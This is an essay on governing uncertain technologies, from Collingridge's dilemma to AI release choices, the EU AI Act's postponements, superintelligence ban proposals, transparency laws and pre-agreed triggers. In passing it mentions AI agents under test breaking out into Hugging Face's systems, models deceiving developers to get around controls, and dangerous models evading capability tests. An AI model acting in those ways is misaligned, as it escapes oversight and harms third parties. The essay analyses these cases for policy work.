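Croy objects that following Collingridge's advice requires the forecasts that Collingridge rules out. In the power plant example, the small plants cost £400 million more if the planners need all the power and save £1.04 billion if they need only 400 megawatts. The small plants are the better choice on average only if the chance of the lower demand is above 28 percent. If planners can't estimate that chance, they don't know whether flexibility is worth paying for.

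With many technologies, even the cost of monitoring for errors is unknown. Croy points out that nobody in 1908 could have said what it would cost to monitor the air for pollution from cars, because they lacked both the foresight and the instruments. A developer can't spend everything on finding and correcting errors, and some errors will turn out to be rare or trivial. Speed may also matter more than flexibility when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS treatment. Croy even doubts that flexible decisions leave more options open, since every decision closes some options and opens others. The aim should therefore be to keep the desirable options, and identifying those also takes some foresight.

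Collingridge would reply that people can judge flexibility from the system itself. They know how long a plant takes to build, how much of the money they could recover and whether the first plant needs special infrastructure before it can run. Ansar and colleagues make a similar argument, borrowed from the writer Nassim Taleb, that anyone can tell a porcelain cup is fragile without predicting what will break it.

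This is a good reply about ranking, but it doesn't show how much to pay. Planners could use their experience of similar decisions to work that out. Suppose one in three past forecasts of electricity demand proved far too high. That is above the 28 percent in the example, so the small plants would be worth the extra money. Croy is right that this is still a forecast, but forecasting how often planners make mistakes is much easier than predicting what a new technology will do.

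The arsenic sprays are a harder case for Collingridge. They needed no large investment and growers could give them up in any season, so a grower in 1880 who looked only at lead time and sunk cost would have considered them very easy to correct. Those two criteria leave out persistence. A chemist could have explained that arsenic is an element and does not break down, but only if someone had thought to ask. Pesticide makers eventually moved to chemicals that break down faster. Checking a technology's properties can therefore replace some predictions about its effects, but people still need an idea of which properties matter.

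Croy's own proposal is more modest. He would make sure that some of the alternatives under development are easy to correct, rather than require this of every technology. This costs less, and it leaves something to switch to if the leading technology goes wrong.

### When one mistake is too many

Morone and Woodhouse give two conditions for ordinary trial and error to work. People must be able to bear the consequences of an error, and clear evidence of the error must arrive fairly soon. The arsenic sprays met both conditions in their effects on bees, but met neither very well in their effects on soil. The consequences of a nuclear meltdown might be too severe to bear, and clear evidence of a mistake in burying nuclear waste might not arrive for centuries.

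Morone and Woodhouse want people in such cases to change the conditions so that trial and error becomes possible, rather than fall back on forecasts. For example, while the early rules on recombinant DNA were in force, scientists used secure laboratories to test some of the worst cases they could imagine, and the results helped to justify relaxing the rules. In the early 1950s, engineers feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable, so they let it boil in small experimental reactors and found that it did not.

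A different approach is needed when evidence comes slowly. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did not have time to try methods of enriching uranium one by one, so it pursued several at once. This was expensive, but it kept one bad choice from delaying the whole project.

Woodhouse and others later called this general approach "intelligent trial and error". Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that it has a limit. A meltdown could follow so many different courses that deliberately causing one would reveal little about the others, and nobody can run a small trial of a change to the whole atmosphere. If a technology could kill millions of people and no safe test resembles the real thing, people must use whatever foresight they have to prevent the first mistake, not just be ready to correct it. The United States had avoided a major technological catastrophe when Morone and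 Woodhouse wrote, but they could not rule out that this was partly luck.

Woodhouse has also argued for a slower pace of innovation. When companies introduce more new products at once, regulators have less attention to give each one. Harm can also take years to appear. Lung cancer took about twenty years to develop in asbestos workers, and manufacturers sold 1,000-megawatt reactors before anyone had much experience with smaller ones. As a thought experiment, he suggests allowing tax deductions only for innovations certified as social priorities, which he thinks might halve the number of innovations. He admits the idea is outlandish by current standards.

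Demos Helsinki proposes that developers and regulators start working together early and keep testing and learning as the technology develops, which it prefers to slowing the technology down. This approach should help when tests give quick answers, but it would not have revealed in two years a cancer that took twenty to appear. Slowing a technology down, however, delays its benefits and sometimes the evidence about its effects.

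### Who can insist on a correction?

By Collingridge's design criteria, leaded petrol was far more flexible than a nuclear plant, because refiners could leave the additive out. It still stayed in use for decades, and the people breathing the fumes had no say in whether it was used.

Cases like this support Genus and Stirling's view that accountability to outsiders matters as much as a technology's design. Collingridge wanted public debate about a technology to continue as long as anyone had criticisms, even after the technology was well established. In his 1992 book he wrote that learning by trial and error requires groups with different interests to share power, "each having a veto".

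But a veto can also protect a mistake. If the lead industry had held one in 1973, it could have blocked the limits on lead. Vetoes are most useful before a commitment, when blocking a decision leaves people free to choose again. Genus and Stirling also criticize Collingridge for never explaining how to identify everyone a technology will affect, or how to give people with little power real influence. They see a tension between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change, which seem to need large changes soon.

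### Four choices about AI

Collingridge and Margetts studied the computerisation of Britain's social security system and concluded that large government computing projects can be inflexible in the same way as Collingridge's other examples, even though nobody has to demolish anything to correct software. How easily AI can be corrected depends a lot on how developers release a model and how organisations use it. The response times below are rough estimates.

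| Choice | Response time | Cost of reversal | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve a model online | Hours or days | Low for the developer, though users must switch | Outsiders' freedom to inspect, adapt and keep the model |
| Publish its weights | No complete recall | No payment can recover every copy | The power to withdraw the model |
| Release it in stages | Days | Low while few people depend on it | Some early income and benefits |
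| Release it to everyone | Days, or months if users resist | High once people depend on it | The chance to find problems in a small group |
| Use several suppliers | Hours or days, if the alternatives are ready | Low | Bulk discounts and simpler maintenance |
| Use one supplier | Weeks or months | Rebuilding and retesting systems | A fallback, and some bargaining power |
| Keep staff who can do the work without AI | Days | Low, apart from some overtime or hiring | Part of the saving on wages |
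| Dismiss them | Months or years | Recruiting and training replacements | The ability to check the AI's work or take it over |

Publishing a model's weights, like spraying with arsenic, takes little time and needs no new infrastructure, but its effects persist. Even if the developer deletes the download page and offers a safer version, people who have copies can keep using them, pass them on or retrain them to remove the safeguards. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later. Being unable to recall a published model matters little if the model can't do serious harm.

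Open weights also make some mistakes easier to correct. Independent researchers can examine the model directly and may find faults that its developer missed or kept quiet about. Users can keep an old version if they dislike the new one, which GPT-4o's users could not do. An open-weight release therefore gives each user more control over a model but society less. Serving a model online is not perfectly reversible either, since thieves may copy the weights, and the developer can't take back dangerous advice the model has already given.

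A developer can publish a model's weights in stages. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would misuse its language model GPT-2, so it published four versions of increasing size between February and November. OpenAI couldn't take back a version after publishing it, but it could have stopped before releasing the largest.

Staging works particularly well for online services because even a small share of their users is a large group. Suppose a service has 100 million users and a new model seriously harms one in 100,000 of them. A trial with 1,000 people would probably miss the problem. A release to 1 percent of users would harm about ten people, and a full release about 1,000. Ten cases may be enough to reveal the problem if someone reports them and connects them to the model.

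Using several suppliers protects a business if one fails or withdraws a model, but only if the business has tested the alternatives on its own work. It gives less protection against faults that all the models share, which can arise if their developers train them on similar data.

Keeping experienced staff also protects against shared faults. Croy made a related argument in 1996 for teaching software that advises teachers rather than replacing them. Teachers can adapt when the software handles a situation badly, so he thought advisory programs would be easier to correct.

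His question about cost applies here too. Suppose an office that uses AI for translation could keep five translators for £200,000 a year. If the AI failed, the office would lose £1 million with the translators and £3 million without them. Keeping them is worthwhile if the chance of failure in any year is above 10 percent. The office knows the translators' pay but has to estimate the chance of failure. It must also give them enough real translation to keep up their skills, which means using AI somewhat less than it could.

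## Should governments restrict first or permit first?

Engineers can't make every technology easy to correct, and companies may not want to pay to do so. Governments therefore need a default while nobody knows whether a new technology is harmful. They can restrict it until its makers show that it is safe, or permit it until somebody shows that it isn't. Two other approaches are meant to avoid this choice. Anticipatory governance means trying to learn more before a technology spreads, and resilience means preparing society to absorb whatever harm comes.

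### Precaution and the superintelligence ban

The weak form of the precautionary principle is that a lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay preventive measures. Governments endorsed it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which covers threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and recommends only cost-effective measures. A government that accepts this form can still decide that a restriction would cost too much. The strong form requires a technology's makers to prove that it is safe before anyone may use it.

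Many countries apply something like the strong form to medicines. Thalidomide led the United States to require rigorous trials of new drugs, as Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) recall in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*. This is workable because a trial on volunteers reveals much of what a drug will do to patients, but it can rule out only fairly common harms. To be 95 percent confident that a product seriously harms fewer than one user in 1,000, its maker needs about 3,000 people to use it with none seriously harmed. For one user in 100,000, the maker needs about 300,000 people, which for many products amounts to a release. Taken literally, the strong form forbids people from using a product until its maker has evidence that can only come from their using it.

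The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a broader objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Restrictions have risks too, such as deaths that a delayed medicine would have prevented, so a rule against every unproven risk would also forbid the restrictions. Sunstein still accepts precaution against catastrophes, where a mistake may leave a society unable to learn from it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had that kind of mistake in mind when they introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve their companies.

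The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need approval before deploying such systems, which is roughly the strong form of precaution. The ban on superintelligence goes further, because no proof of safety would lift it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass Congress. One supporter, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path. Anyone who agrees with him has good reason to want a ban, but nobody knows how to measure the probability of such a catastrophe.

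The bill's definitions are a more immediate problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. If so, the bill would take away products that people and businesses depend on, and would face the costs and resistance Collingridge expected from late control. Congress could set the threshold well above today's models, but regulators would then have to recognise a dangerous model before its developer finished building it, and current tests are too unreliable for that. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. This would mainly affect developers, whose practices are still fairly easy to change.

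### Exploring several futures

Supporters of anticipatory governance want people to imagine several ways a technology might develop and revise their plans as evidence comes in. Responsible innovation applies this to research. Genus and Stirling report that its supporters want researchers to consult the public, reflect on the purpose of their work, and change course in response.

The best-known British example is SPICE, a project on cooling the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. Its researchers planned a small-scale test of the delivery system, pumping water up a hose to a balloon. The funders required approval from an independent panel, and the researchers postponed the test on the panel's advice. They later discovered that a colleague had filed a patent, which raised a conflict of interest. Fondazione Bassetti (2013) stresses that the team then cancelled the test without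 an order from outside.

The process changed what the researchers did, although the patent and doubts about regulation make it hard to say how much of the change the panel caused. For some years, only scholars who had taken part published reflections on the case. SPICE was also easy to stop, since it had no customers and only one small test to cancel.

The European Union tried responsible innovation on a far larger scale in Horizon 2020, its research programme of nearly €80 billion, with modest results. IHS's *The EU Promotes Responsible Research and Innovation in Principle* reports that the idea appeared in strategy documents, appeared less in the calls for proposals and was largely absent from the criteria for judging applications. An applicant could therefore ignore it and lose few marks. *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020* (2022),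 based on 112 interviews, attributes the failure to conflicts with economic aims and scientific culture, a shortage of money and confusion about what the term meant.

More deeply, Genus and Stirling worry that institutions often make the important commitments before they invite the public to comment. People may then discuss how to carry out a plan without being able to choose a different one. Even a good discussion would not make the power problem any smaller in that case.

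For AI, *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), a report by the Irish government advisory council NESC, recommends scenario planning and continuous monitoring alongside European law. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) reports that Singapore's media regulator already drafts guidelines in advance for some technologies, including deepfake detection.

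In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose that scientists simulate a technology that doesn't exist yet, randomly assign people to different versions of it and measure what they do. They did something similar with driverless cars, asking people whom a car should save in an unavoidable crash. One online experiment collected more than 40 million decisions. People thought cars should save as many lives as possible, but they wanted to buy cars that put the passengers first. A government could learn from this that carmakers might sell cars most people would vote against.

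Other researchers tested whether people would cooperate with software agents long before such agents were common. People cooperated less with a cooperative machine than with a person, because they thought exploiting a machine was acceptable. Rahwan and colleagues think such findings gave society a head start, but admit it is hard to tell whether companies used them.

The participants may also not represent future users well, and the experimenters have to guess what the technology will look like. A simulation of social media in 2000 might have tested the wrong features, just as Congress regulated the wrong machine for copying music. Rahwan and colleagues quote the remark that good science fiction should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". Yet they concede that driverless cars' effects on commuting and land use are hard to study this way, so they concentrate on attitudes and early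 adoption. People in 1908 could have learned from such experiments that buyers would enjoy speed, but probably not that suburbs would grow around the car.

### Permission first, with courts to follow

Thierer calls his alternative "permissionless innovation", under which anyone who wants to restrict a new technology should have to show that it is seriously harmful. He argues that a society that plans around worst cases will never discover a technology's greatest benefits. When something goes wrong, he would rely first on existing law, including product liability and consumer protection, and on voluntary standards, which an industry can revise faster than a parliament can amend a statute.

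General law can deal with some AI cases. In 2020 a Dutch court needed no special AI law to rule that SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights. Courts are also fairly well placed to handle California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim is known and the company has plenty of money.

But the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1984 that liability gives companies too little reason to be careful if victims are unlikely to sue or the company couldn't pay for the harm. People are unlikely to sue when each of them loses only a little. Suppose an AI product costs a million people £20 each, and a lawsuit costs £500. Nobody will sue alone, so unless the victims can bring a joint claim, the company can ignore £20 million of harm. Sometimes people don't know they've been harmed. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* notes that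 it can be difficult to tell whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged a job applicant.

The second problem is that a company may be unable to pay for very large harms. Suppose a company worth £10 billion sells a product with a 1 percent chance of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is £10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only £100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on safety, even if spending £5 billion would remove the danger. Compulsory insurance would help a little, but no insurer could cover the full loss. If the damage is irreversible, compensation also comes too late to protect the people harmed.

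Voluntary standards don't fill this gap very well. As Currie and colleagues point out, professional associations usually can't punish members beyond expelling them or damaging their reputations.

Thierer's approach suits a product whose harms are limited, easy to notice and easy to trace. It is a good default for most uses of AI, such as translation or spam filtering. He is also right that the benefits a restriction prevents are hard to see. Eguiluz and colleagues reply that regulation can help an industry by making people trust it. They note that a passenger's risk of a fatal crash was one in 25,000 on a North American flight in 1959, and more recently one in 29 million on a flight in the United States or Europe. Better engines and navigation also contributed, but strict rules clearly did not stop people from flying.

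### Will slow adoption leave time to adapt?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, because it takes time to invent methods, turn them into useful products and get organisations to adopt those products. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and the work in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

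If they are right, governments have time to learn from AI's effects and should focus on resilience, which means limiting damage and recovering quickly. They argue, for example, for improving email security rather than trying to train models never to write fraudulent messages, because a model often can't distinguish a fraudulent message from an ordinary advertisement. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because one company's failure could then affect everyone.

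Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Since then AI has taken over most of the coding at the leading AI companies, much faster than electricity spread through factories. But programmers can test code easily and replace it within minutes, which a hospital can't do with a treatment, so adoption in software may not predict adoption in other work. Two years is also too short a time to disprove a forecast about decades.

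The incidents of 2026 offer evidence for both sides. The surge in known software flaws supports the case for resilience, because AI helped defenders find flaws before most attackers could use them. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to reconcile with that case. OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out, so the harm did not depend on anyone adopting them. Slow adoption does not protect against accidents during development, which is when the sponsors of the superintelligence ban expect the worst accident.

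Slow adoption also gives people time to act, but they may not use it, as the decades of inaction over leaded petrol show. Resilience works best alongside other policies, for harms that a society can survive and will notice.

### The EU AI Act, written early and postponed later

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these approaches. It bans a few uses of AI, requires precautions for risky ones and leaves most other uses alone. Eguiluz and colleagues defend it as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma that acts early enough to prevent harm and remains flexible, but the Act's history supports only part of that claim.

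The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. Software for choosing job applicants was high-risk, while a spam filter was not. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it did not fit these categories. National governments had begun to discuss such models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they left most of the details for later. Currie and colleagues describe how ChatGPT's rapid spread led Italy to ban it temporarily and the EU to speed up its negotiations on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the final text, published in July 2024, has a separate chapter on these models.

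The EU benefited from the kind of delay that people usually complain about when they discuss the pacing problem. The extra time let lawmakers correct a poor early guess before it became law. If they had finished the law in mid-2022, it would have covered CV-screening software but not the language model that job applicants would soon be using to write CVs.

The EU then delayed the timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

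| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight bans, including social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale by August |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or of children | Not in the original law | December 2026 |
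| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the amendments, attributes the postponement of the high-risk duties to delays in writing technical standards and creating national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive. This explanation is true but incomplete. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver by April 2025. They missed that deadline and another in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

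Businesses had also been pressing for a delay. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The timetable alone can't show whether unreadiness or pressure mattered more. But the duties for general-purpose models, which fall on some of the world's richest companies, kept their starting date. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement also began on schedule, on 2 August 2026. The general-purpose duties rely on a code of practice that already existed, so this fits the official explanation better than one based on industry power alone.

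Other changes have less to do with missing standards. The amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component and weakened a duty to make sure that staff understand AI. They also took machinery out of the Act's high-risk rules and gave the Commission until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the separate law on machines. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. They fear that narrowing the definition further could take such brakes out of the high-risk category. The machinery safeguards are due to start on the same day as those for other products, but this depends on the Commission meeting its deadline.

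Raposo (2026), arguing from the opposite side in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, the EU will face the same argument again in 2027. Postponing the sandboxes makes that more likely, because they were supposed to show companies and regulators how the rules work in practice. Eguiluz and colleagues counted them among the Act's main sources of flexibility.

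The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards and guidance were available. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates give companies more certainty and remove an incentive for the industry experts who work on the standards to delay them. But the duties could then begin before the standards are ready, which is the problem the delay was meant to avoid.

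The early bans have lasted best. Few European businesses depended on social scoring, so few had a reason to fight for it, and a ban needs less technical preparation than a duty to test a product. Once people could see what "nudification" apps did to their victims, the EU also banned those apps, in the same amendments that relaxed other rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records a final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

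One of the less noticed provisions may make AI harder to correct. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties begin can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company that sells its first hiring program on 1 December 2027 therefore avoids duties that would apply to an identical program launched a day later. If fixing a serious flaw requires a significant design change, the company has to choose between leaving the flaw alone and taking on all the new duties. Most AI companies change their products often enough to lose the exemption fairly soon, but those that improve their systems least will keep it longest.

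## What can be set up now so that control remains possible later?

The European Union decided what its AI rules would require before the standards and authorities needed to apply them were ready. A government could instead build the means of control now, such as expert staff, sources of information and legal powers, and decide what to restrict when it knows more.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a detailed case for this approach. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and they argue from four premises:

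1. Within ten years, AI may change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to deal with them.
3. Governments will have to oversee it to some degree, because it will have military uses.
4. Building the capacity to oversee it takes years, so governments can't wait until it exists.

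The second premise is Collingridge's information problem. The fourth is closer to the pacing problem than to the power problem, because it is about how slowly governments prepare rather than how entrenched AI has become.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well. They recommend several measures:

- Developers would report test results and security precautions to a government office, and publish whatever is not sensitive. Auditors would later check what they said.
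- Employees could report a serious danger without being punished, even if nobody had broken a law. American railway workers already have this protection.
- Congress would give more money and a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models.
- The government would write detailed security standards for AI companies and could make them a condition of federal contracts. It can't control the use of a model that a foreign power has already stolen.
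- Agencies would recruit more technical experts than they currently need, and keep a reserve of outside experts to call on in an emergency.
- Regulators, not legislatures, would define which models a rule covers, so that they could update the definition quickly.

California's vetoed safety bill of 2024 illustrates the last point. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it still made the threshold look badly out of date. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill.

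### Is almost any expense justified?

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these preparations. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would be worth taking, because so much depends on how the arrival of very powerful AI goes.

Whether a measure that will probably be wasted is still worth funding depends on how much it would achieve if it worked. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a $1 billion programme has a 5 percent chance of working. If success would lower the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the programme is worth $5 billion on average. If it would lower the probability by only a thousandth of a point, the programme is worth $50 million, and the government should spend the money on something else.

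Experts are also scarcer than money. A few thousand people at most can test the most capable models, and an expert who joins one agency can't join another. Political capital is limited too, so a government that uses it to pass a reporting law may have none left for a stronger one. The argument gives better support for the claim that governments currently spend too little than for the claim that they should hardly consider the cost. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much as the United States gives CAISI, and Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little.

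### Would the powers still be there when needed?

Winter and Bullock describe one low-effort measure that did not last. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security precautions. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea. The government abandoned the proposal anyway after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

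The proposal shows that a measure can fail even when the industry accepts it. Some conservatives had objected to its legal basis, a law meant for defence production, so its failure isn't evidence that industry lobbying defeats such measures. A statute would be harder to remove, since Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count.

Congress can leave a statute in place and stop funding it. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on the effects of new technologies. It cut off the office's funding in 1995 but has never repealed the law that established it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about mandatory testing of AI models, which would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. An industry could therefore weaken such a power by getting its funding cut,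 without having to win a public argument for repeal.

### Would governments know when to use them?

Winter and Bullock want governments to act if it becomes clear that regulation is needed. Collingridge would object that this usually becomes clear too late. Winter and Bullock themselves warn that a government that starts building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance. The same warning applies to a government that has the capacity but is waiting until the need is clear to use it.

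In a later article, Bullock (2026) admits that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate, and that he can't promise nobody will abuse the new powers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that safety advocates had concentrated on measures that preserve options, such as transparency laws, because little else seemed possible, and that these measures "are not enough".

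Preparation could still improve whatever a government eventually does. Winter and Bullock warn that an unprepared government may regulate suddenly and badly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation now consider his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden proposed. The executives are not neutral, but this is the kind of outcome Winter and Bullock warned about.

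Their claim that the burden on companies would be negligible is most convincing for reports and whistleblower protection, and they concede that audits would cost more. They also argue that their measures are more politically realistic than stricter ones, but in Congress the difference has been small. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits.

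### Transparency and incident reports

States have had more success. California's transparency law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. Such a developer has to do three main things:

1. It publishes a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follows it.
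2. When it releases a new model, it publishes a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments.
3. It reports a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tells the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Its requirements are due to begin on 1 January 2027.

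These laws mostly require what the leading companies already did voluntarily. This keeps compliance cheap and stops a company from quietly dropping the practice when it becomes inconvenient. But each company writes its own plan, so it can limit its obligations by promising little. The largest fine in California is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

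The definition of an incident matters even more. California counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies may therefore not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody. Similarly, the law's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team who found a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts.

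Even supporters of transparency consider it not enough on its own. Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, but says transparency is not sufficient for advanced AI. In a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition argues that voluntary transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards.

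### Triggers agreed in advance

A transparency law may reveal a danger without requiring anyone to respond. The 1926 warning about leaded petrol, for example, obliged nobody to look again. A trigger fixes the response beforehand. Winter and Bullock call such rules "if-then commitments". To write one, a legislature or regulator has to settle several things:

1. It chooses something to measure, such as a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack without help.
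2. It sets the level that counts as dangerous.
3. It decides who does the measuring, preferably someone other than the developer.
4. It states what happens when a model reaches that level, and who can lift the restriction afterwards.

An incident can also be the trigger. For example, if AI agents break out of a test and into another company's systems, the developer might have to suspend similar tests until an outside investigator reports. No American law required a response like this before the Hugging Face break-in.

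Triggers help with the power problem because people agree on the response before they know which company will have to bear it. They also impose almost no burden if the dangerous ability never appears. Their weakness is that dangerous abilities are hard to measure reliably. Suppose 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. For every 100 models, it will flag 4 dangerous ones and about 10 safe ones, so most of its alarms will be false.

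A regulator could handle this by responding mildly to a first failure, such as with a short delay for a second test. If the second test is just as accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 3 dangerous models and 1 safe one will fail both. The government can then justify a much harsher response. But nearly 2 of the 5 dangerous models will have passed at least one test, and more would do so if they could detect the tests.

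Some quantities are also too uncertain for a precise threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a law had required a slowdown at 1.5 times the earlier rate, Anthropic could have argued that nobody had shown it was over the limit.

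### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Parliaments find it hard both to pass laws and to repeal them. A law with an expiry date ends unless they vote to renew it, so it doesn't stay in force just because they fail to act.

Whether an expiry date is an advantage depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose Congress has a one in five chance of passing any particular AI bill in time. Then a permanent restriction that turns out to be pointless has a four in five chance of staying, and an expiring restriction that turns out to be vital has a four in five chance of lapsing. Expiry dates therefore suit costly rules against doubtful harms, but they are dangerous for rules that a powerful industry dislikes. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. The ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents never had to pass a repeal.

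Legislators can also put an expiry date on a limit to regulation. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, did this with its override of state laws on the development of AI models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. States would have got their powers back after three years unless Congress acted. This was a big improvement on the ten-year ban of 2025, although several generations of models can appear in three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

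A scheduled review is milder than an expiry date. It requires someone to look at the evidence on a fixed date, but the rule stays as it is unless somebody changes it. This makes a review safer but also easier to ignore.

### Powers that experts can adjust

Parson's remedies, in the last part of *Social Control of Technological Risks*, go further than Winter and Bullock's. He expects more risks of the hardest kinds, and thinks governments will sometimes have to restrict a technology early, without knowing exactly which restrictions it needs. His example is gene-editing kits, which sold for about $200 when he wrote. Once thousands of hobbyists have them, a government can hardly supervise every home, so it must either act earlier or hope for the best.

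He proposes three changes. Risk assessments should become more exploratory and ask how people might want to use a new ability, and they should state how uncertain the answers are. Governments should be able to tighten, loosen or redirect controls as they learn. Legislatures should delegate more authority to technically competent bodies, including some authority to decide what the rules cover.

The Montreal Protocol's members agreed in advance on which limits they could later tighten easily. In outline, expert panels report on the science and on substitutes for the controlled chemicals, and the members review the treaty's limits at least every four years. They can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, by a two-thirds vote if necessary, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires each country's consent.

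Parson accepts that delegation moves some power from elected politicians to experts, and that companies would need a way to challenge decisions. Delegation also faces legal obstacles in the United States, where the Supreme Court has limited how much rule-making Congress can hand to agencies. In June 2026 the Court also ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A reader of Bullock's article commented that this makes it much harder to build an expert staff. A president who can dismiss the experts can also loosen a control for reasons unrelated to evidence.

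Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because they worry about abuse. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. But people might want the government to have those same powers in a real emergency.

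### Slowing development at the frontier

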